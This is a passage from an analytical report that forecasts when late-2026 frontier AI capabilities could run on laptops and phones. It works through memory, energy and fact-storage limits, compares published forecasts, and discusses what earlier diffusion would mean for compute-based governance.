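Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many such bits a parameter can hold. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with random details such as birth date, university and employer. Because the details were random, a model could only memorise them, which made it possible to calculate how much information it had stored. With enough training, every model reached about 2 bits per parameter, whatever its size or shape.

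The amount of information a parameter can store varies with the experimental set-up. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits or somewhat more for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 using random labels. In all of these experiments, capacity was a few bits per parameter at most, and *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) confirms that it grows in proportion to the model's size.

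Allen-Zhu and Li also tested quantization and found that storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The next table applies their figures to a device with 16 GB of memory, first assuming the model fills all of it, then assuming it fills only the 8 GB that the operating system, context and software leave free on an ordinary laptop.

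| Storage per parameter | Parameters in 16 GB | Facts, in bits | Parameters in 8 GB | Facts, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 16 billion | 32 billion | 8 billion | 16 billion |
| 4 bits | 32 billion | 22 billion | 16 billion | 11 billion |

The 4-bit model has twice as many parameters as the 8-bit model but holds about a third fewer facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one method of quantizing finished models, and a better one might lose less. The 8-bit model on a laptop could hold at most 16 billion bits, or 2 GB. An invented person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer take about 47 bits, so the model could memorise these facts for at most about 340 million people.

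Real models store well under 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, because they also have to store language and skills and because their training text repeats few facts often enough. In experiments, reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 100 exposures gave only 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell 20-fold. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks the source of a page, reduced the loss to 2-fold. Better training data could therefore increase how much small models know, but an 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits, four times the amount reached in these experiments.

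*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a rough measure of how far a laptop model is from the frontier in factual knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the paper's factual questions, from which the paper estimates that the model has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. By the same rule, a typical 15-billion-parameter model would answer about 43%. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by only 2.3 percentage points on average and did not help with the most obscure facts.

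### Looking things up instead

A device can avoid this limit by keeping facts outside the model. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024, and they estimate that the distinct content of English textbooks adds under 16 billion more. At an assumed 6 bytes a word, both would take at most 123 GB before compression, which fits on a phone with 256 GB of flash storage. A search program finds the relevant passage, and the model reads only that. With an internet connection, the phone needn't store the text.

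A retrieved passage takes up working memory, reading it uses time and battery, and the model has to search for the right thing to find it. A doctor who knows of a rare disease may recognise it from a few symptoms, while a model that has never stored the disease's name might not search for it. A small model with search should therefore match a large one on direct questions sooner than on problems that depend on connecting facts the question doesn't mention.

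Another way around the limit of main memory is to keep the model in flash storage, as Apple does with its largest on-device model. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixtures of 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, and these stored 1.3 times fewer facts than dense models of the same total size. A phone could therefore draw on more facts than fit in its main memory, provided it loads the right experts.

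### Which limits bind within ten years

The last table compares the remaining room for improvement with the rates of improvement measured in earlier sections. The ordinary-chip row uses the 85-fold gain that remains after Rubin, and the years are counted from 2026.

| Limit | Room left | Years until it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts per parameter | 4-fold at most over the 8-bit experiments | binding now, unless the device looks facts up |
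| Fewer bits per parameter | 4 bits down to 1 | a few years |
| Energy to read parameters from memory | unknown without new memory designs | binding now for dense models on phones |
| Ordinary chips | about 85-fold | 13 at 40% a year, 19 at 26% |
| Training methods, if Forethought is right | 12 orders of magnitude | 15 at 6-fold a year, 7 to 10 at 57- to 16-fold |
| Landauer's limit | 6.5 orders of magnitude | 44 at 40% a year |

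Chips could reach their efficiency limit early. If the uncertainty that Ho and colleagues report follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, chips that improve 40% a year have about a one-in-four chance of reaching the limit by 2036. At 26% a year, the chance is about one in ten. Progress would probably slow before chips reached the limit, as it has for LEDs.

Software efficiency, at its fastest measured rates of improvement, would reach its limits sooner than chip efficiency. Even if 12 orders of magnitude of improvement remain, a 57-fold yearly fall in the training needed to match a known capability would use them up by about 2033. If 9 remain, it would take about five years.

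## Turning a rate into a date: worked forecasts

If the memory needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, an AI model as good as the leading open-weight models of late 2026 could fit on an ordinary laptop in about 2030. Other defensible rates give dates from 2028 to the 2040s, and the rate affects the date more than any other input does.

### The procedure

The forecaster first names a capability and the date it appeared, because "frontier AI" means something different every few months. The forecaster then specifies the device and how much of its memory and battery the owner would give up. For each of memory, speed and energy, dividing what the job needs by what the device can supply gives a gap, G. Each gap needs its own yearly improvement factor, g, preferably from a record of that same resource. Closing a gap takes ln G / ln g years, and the resource that takes longest sets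 the date.

This forecast is for AI at the frontier level of late 2026. Developers of closed models don't publish their sizes, so the forecast uses an open-weight model, Mistral's Large 4, which activates 52 billion of its trillion parameters at a time (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral's compressed version needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips. By Mistral's figures, the model solved 41% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, against 40% for GLM-5.3.

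Mistral Large 4 is probably some months behind the closed frontier, since GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. The best open-weight models are closer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days they took to reach earlier frontier scores and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader on 3 December, was 93 days behind.

The device is a laptop with 16 GB of memory, 12 GB of which is available to the model. This is a generous assumption, since such a laptop usually has only about 8 GB to spare.

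### Memory

At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take 500 GB. The gap is 500 / 12, or about 42-fold.

The table also includes two larger stand-ins. *Kimi K3* (2026), the documentation for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports 2.8 trillion parameters, already stored in a 4-bit format. The model comes within a point of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model of mid-2026, on graduate-level science questions and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but trails it by ten points on HLE, a harder test of expert knowledge. The other stand-in is GPT-5.5, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimated to have 4.7 trillion parameters, based on its recall of facts.

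| Stand-in for the frontier | Memory at 4 bits | Gap | Years at 3% a year | Years at a 2.6-year doubling | Years at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 500 GB | 42-fold | 126 | 14 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 117-fold | 161 | 18 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (estimated) | 2,350 GB | 196-fold | 179 | 20 | 4.8 |

Electric light has improved at roughly the 3% rate since 1883, and computers after 2000 followed the 2.6-year doubling. Threefold a year is close to the rate at which open-weight AI prices fell in *The Price of Progress*, excluding the effect of cheaper chips. For Mistral Large 4, the three rates give dates of about 2153, 2040 and spring 2030, respectively.

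A fivefold error in the model's size shifts the threefold date by only a year and a half, but using the computer rate instead of the threefold rate delays the forecast by more than ten years. Doubling the laptop's memory, or storing parameters in 2 bits without losing accuracy, would bring the threefold date forward by less than eight months.

### Why a price or computing rate may not hold for memory

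None of the three rates measures memory. The computer rate describes energy per calculation, and a chip that uses half the energy still has to hold every parameter. The price of a token depends mostly on how many parameters the model activates, how many users share the chip, and how much profit the seller takes. If Mistral halved the active parameters and kept the total at a trillion, the price could fall by almost half, but the laptop would still need 500 GB of memory.

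The most relevant record is the number of parameters a model needs to reach a fixed score, and how fast that number falls depends on the ability being tested. On general and reasoning benchmarks it has fallen about 12-fold a year, which would close the 42-fold gap in 1.5 years, by mid-2028. For recall of facts, it has fallen at most 1.3-fold a year and perhaps not at all. At 1.3-fold a year the gap would take 14 years to close, and with no improvement only more memory could close it. The shorter forecast applies to a laptop that can look facts up, because it needs only the gains in reasoning.

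We can test the procedure on a past case, GPT-4. Its 900 GB is 75 times the laptop's 12 GB. Someone forecasting in June 2023 at a rate of threefold a year would have expected a match after 3.9 years, in spring 2027.

In Epoch AI's data, small models matched GPT-4 much sooner than forecast. Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond after ten months, by 33% to 31%. This is weak evidence, because guessing on these four-choice questions scores 25%. On LM Arena, Mistral Small 3 equalled GPT-4's rating in January 2025, after about 19 months. Its 24 billion parameters take exactly 12 GB, so the memory needed had fallen about 14-fold a year, and the forecast that assumed a threefold fall each year was more than two years too late.

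At the same pace, a laptop would run a model at Mistral Large 4's level in spring 2028. It will probably take longer, because GPT-4 was the first model at its level, while Mistral Large 4 followed others at its level and probably has less inefficiency left to remove. LM Arena scores also favour pleasant short answers, which are easier for a small model than long programming jobs.

Index scores from different months can mislead. In December 2026, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a laptop-sized model, scored 11 on the Artificial Analysis index. Qwen3.6 35B A3B, which also has fewer than 4 billion active parameters, had scored 43 earlier that year. The index must have become harder, since small models did not get worse, so a forecaster can't join the two scores into one curve.

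### Energy on a phone battery

A phone uses about 0.25 joules per token for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. If energy rises in proportion to active parameters, Mistral Large 4, with 52 billion active, would use 52 / 8 times as much, or about 1.6 joules per token, on a phone that could hold it.

The table gives the gap for four tasks, assuming the owner is willing to use a tenth of a 15 Wh battery, or 1.5 Wh, on each. The 84,000-token figure is MiniCPM5's average output per task on the Artificial Analysis index. The last row uses the UK AI Security Institute's token limit for one hacking attempt, which overstates the energy because the model reads much of that text rather than writing it.

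| Task | Tokens | Energy | Gap | Years at 3% a year | Years at a 2.6-year doubling | Years at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 0.23 Wh | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer after long reasoning | 10,500 | 4.7 Wh | 3.2-fold | 39 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Average index task | 84,000 | 38 Wh | 25-fold | 109 | 12 | 2.9 |
| Hacking attempt at the limit | 2.5 million | 1,130 Wh | 750-fold | 224 | 25 | 6.0 |

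A 12 GB phone can spare about 7 GB, so its memory gap is 71-fold and would take 3.9 years to close at threefold a year. Memory therefore determines the date for the first three tasks, and energy for the last. The speed gap would close sooner than the memory gap. A phone that reads 115 GB a second could produce 4.4 tokens a second with this model, and would reach 20 in 1.4 years, also at threefold a year.

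However, the gaps do not close independently, and a smaller model may not save energy in proportion to its size. A model that fits in 7 GB has about 14 billion parameters. If it is dense, it uses all of them for every token, so the total parameter count has fallen 71-fold but the number used per token has fallen only 3.7-fold. An 84,000-token task would take 10 Wh, two-thirds of the battery, and the phone would need almost an hour and a half to generate the output. If chip efficiency improved 40% a year, it would take nearly six more years to cut the energy to 1.5 Wh.

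MiniCPM5 avoids most of this by activating only 2.77 billion of its 15 billion parameters. On the same assumptions, it would use about 2 Wh for the task and could finish in under twenty minutes. The resource that determines the date therefore depends partly on whether developers build small models as mixtures of experts.

Frontier systems increasingly split a job among several agents, each writing its own long reasoning. Ten agents the size of MiniCPM5 would use 20 Wh on such a task, more than a full phone charge. Gaming computers are better suited to this. Osman describes running about 15 agents, each using a 27-billion-parameter model, on eight older gaming cards that once held a single copy of Llama 2 70B. A forecast for one model answering one question is therefore a poor guide to when a phone could match a team of agents in a data centre.

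### How wide the range is

Farmer and Lafond's error rule turns a single date into a range. The range starts in the year when the forecast gain, raised by one standard deviation, reaches 42-fold, and ends in the year when the gain lowered by one standard deviation does.

| Rate | Years of data | Central forecast | Typical range | One chance in twenty of taking longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 5 | 3.4 years (2030) | 2 to 8 years (2028 to 2035) | about 20 years |
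| Doubling every 2.6 years | 20 | 14 years (2040) | 10 to 22 years (2036 to 2048) | about 29 years |

With five years of data, the late end of the forecast range is about four times as far away as the early end, and with twenty years it is about twice as far. After 3.4 years, the memory needed might have fallen by 3-fold to 500-fold.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The price series behind the threefold rate covers only 18 months, not five years. The rule also comes from the costs of technologies, nearly all of which improved more slowly than threefold a year. It covers only the uncertainty within one record, while the evidence on parameters gives a 12-fold change for one kind of ability and almost none for another.

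### Published forecasts

Most people who have published dates expect small devices to catch up sooner than the threefold calculation implies. Osman, whose forecast is the earliest, expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one 32 GB gaming card by late 2027, about 18 months after his talk, and calls that conservative. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and the card has room for about 40 billion, so the model is 19 times too large. Meeting his date would require the number of parameters needed for the same capability to fall 7-fold each year.

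Osman relies on the finding that the parameters needed for a fixed capability halve every three and a half months, which would close the gap in 15 months. The study behind that finding tested 51 base models on five benchmarks, none of which involved long agent tasks. Osman also says he predicted in December that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on a single workstation card, and that one did by March, but he names no test. At a slower improvement rate of threefold a year, his date would slip to early 2029.

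Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, forecasts when a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 will run on an ordinary MacBook Air. The forecast assumes open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months and extends the benchmark trends for models of each size. It ignores improvements in laptops, which makes it cautious in that respect. But Pateder expects real-world performance to trail the benchmarks by another 6 to 12 months, which could push a 2029 date into 2030. If a model at Fable 5's level needs as much memory as Kimi K3, that requirement must fall nearly 7-fold a year to fit the laptop by the start of 2029, or about 4-fold a year to fit by the end of 2029.

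The blogger solresol forecasts by adding up lags rather than projecting resources. The blogger estimates that capabilities take 4 to 8 months to reach open-weight models, another 10 to 20 to reach a consumer graphics card, and 12 more to reach an ordinary office computer, for a total of 26 to 40 months. The implied lag for a consumer card, 14 to 28 months, is longer than the 6 to 12 months Epoch AI measured for a gaming card. On this forecast, models like Anthropic's Mythos would run on consumer cards in 2028 or 2029, and office computers would reach Fable 5's level in autumn 2029, the slow end of the blogger's range.

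The step from graphics cards to office computers is based on few cases. In one, Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model running on an old office desktop, now comes close to GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023, and that lag falls within the range. Solresol also admits to having forecast poorly in the past, erring on the cautious side.

| Forecast | Capability | Device | Date | Yearly fall in memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
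| Osman | GLM-5.2 | gaming card, 32 GB | late 2027 | 7-fold |
| Pateder | Claude Fable 5 | ordinary laptop | by 2029 | 4- to 7-fold |
| solresol | Claude Fable 5 | office computer | autumn 2029 | about 4-fold |
| Threefold rate | Mistral Large 4 | laptop with 12 GB free | 2030 | 3-fold |

The last column uses Kimi K3's size and 12 GB of free memory for Fable 5. The forecasts differ less than their dates suggest, because they all need the memory required for a fixed capability to fall 3- to 7-fold a year. That is slower than the past rate on reasoning benchmarks and much faster than the past rate on recall. All four forecasts would be wrong if small models turned out to need the facts that large ones store.

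### When the frontier keeps moving

People will compare a laptop that reaches the 2026 frontier in 2030 with the frontier of 2030. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper computing and better methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, including for the richest developers.

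The model has a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches a new capability first, then the medium-sized one, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company is far ahead. In practice the lead can grow, because the largest developers also increase their spending fastest.

Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to shrink where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger model improves accuracy very little. Where people compete directly, as in stock trading or a lawsuit, someone with a small lead can still take most of the reward.

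Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that ceilings are common enough for small models to converge on large ones. They start from a measured relation between a model's loss and the operations C used to train it:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Two developers each start with a training budget of $1,000 a year. One keeps its spending constant, and better methods (2.8-fold a year) and better chips (1.4-fold) raise its effective computing 3.9-fold a year. The other, a frontier developer, gets the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, so its effective computing grows 14-fold a year. The ratio between the two therefore grows 3.6-fold a year.

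| Years after the start | Frontier developer's lead in effective computing | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (the peak) | 70-fold | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion-fold | 0.01 |

The lead in computing keeps growing, but the lead in loss peaks early and then shrinks, because each further reduction in loss takes more computing than the last.

For running models, Gundlach and colleagues expect even faster convergence. They assume that a user with a fixed budget per token can afford a model 9 times as large each year because prices are falling. Falling prices don't expand a phone's memory in the same way. In their model, the frontier's actual computing grows about 5-fold a year, and model size grows as the square root of that, or about 2.2-fold. A phone would therefore gain on the frontier only if, each year, a model of fixed size came to match one more than 2.2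 times as large. The past rate for reasoning, 12-fold a year, is well above that threshold, and the rate for recall, 1.3-fold, is below it.

Their data fit this split only loosely. On the MMLU-Pro exam, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly narrowed the gap with the best models. When they grouped models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, though they call the data inconclusive.

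### Objections to convergence

The main weakness of the argument is that loss isn't what users care about, and OpenAI's record shows that loss can stay flat while models improve. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their model may not apply to AI trained by trial and error or on AI-generated data, because such training can teach skills that are rare or missing in human text.

The same research group revised the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that any measure with an upper limit converges, however fast the frontier's computing grows. A measure without an upper limit converges only if it rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing, which very few useful measures do.

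The same ability can fall on either side. Suppose a job has n independent steps and the model fails each one with probability ε. The longest job it finishes half the time is about

n = 0.69 / ε

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and for one that gets 99.9% right the figure is about 690. Their scores on a test of single steps are less than one point apart and converging, but the better model can finish jobs ten times as long. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a developer with a growing budget can keep that lead.

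A cheap phone now beats any human at chess, so a person looking for a strong opponent gains nothing from a supercomputer. A larger chess program still beats the phone, however. Similarly, Pateder reports that Fable 5 is no better than older models at planning a dinner but far better at difficult programming.

Long reasoning and teams of agents make the comparison harder. Fogelson and colleagues show that the convergence result carries over to computing spent on answers when the score has a limit, but they leave open what happens when one side increases its training and reasoning together, as frontier developers now do. They also warn that gaps usually widen before they narrow, so a forecaster who expects eventual convergence should still expect the gap to grow for years.

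### What the dates mean for controls on computing

Several proposals for governing AI rely on frontier models needing thousands of specialised chips in a few places. Governments could license or inspect the largest training runs and restrict chip exports. Gundlach and colleagues cite thresholds of 10^26 training operations in US policy and 10^25 in the European Union.

If capabilities move to small devices, such controls weaken over time. If the training computation needed to reach a known level falls 16-fold a year, matching today's 10^26-operation models would take less than 10^25 operations after ten months. At 6-fold a year, that drop would take about fifteen months. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total computing may not keep frontier abilities from spreading. They suggest regulators may need to look at data, algorithms and research results instead. For abilities with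 a ceiling, Fogelson and colleagues regard chip export controls as a delay, not a permanent barrier.

Governments also have less time than the laptop date suggests. Anyone can download Mistral Large 4 and run it on four data-centre chips, far too few to fall under any rule aimed at large clusters. A company, criminal group or foreign government with a small server has to wait only the three to ten months by which open-weight models trail the frontier. Solresol expects open-weight models capable of serious cyberattacks or advanced biological research between April and August 2027, and thinks policing them will become impossible once they run on consumer graphics cards, because a card fits in a suitcase.

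Supporters of controls can answer that delay is valuable. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest developers will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous ability, so overseeing a handful of companies addresses the worst risks for a while. That leaves time to test the models, warn others and build defences, for example by using the leading model to find software flaws before weaker copies spread. They concede that this may fail in biology, where an attack can be much easier than a cure.

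Developers often distil or compress small models from large ones. Rules for large developers can therefore affect what laptops run several years later, through decisions about releasing weights, protecting them from theft and limiting how others copy outputs. Pilz and colleagues note that developers can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

Even when one laptop can run a dangerous model, running a hundred thousand copies at once still takes a data centre. Controls on clusters can only postpone harms that depend on a single success, such as guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon. Other harms grow with scale, such as attacks on many targets at once. For those, large amounts of computing power would remain an advantage and a point of control.

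Governments could also require high-end chips to run only approved code, as phones and games consoles often do, or restrict research that makes training cheaper. Such rules could stay effective for longer than inspections of a few data centres, but they would affect far more people, and independent researchers would be hard to stop. How soon governments would need them depends on the harm they want to prevent. Individuals may be able to run late-2026 capabilities at home at some point in the typical range of 2028 to 2035. If governments want to prevent that, it would make sense to plan for 2028, because new rules take years to write and a released model cannot be recalled.
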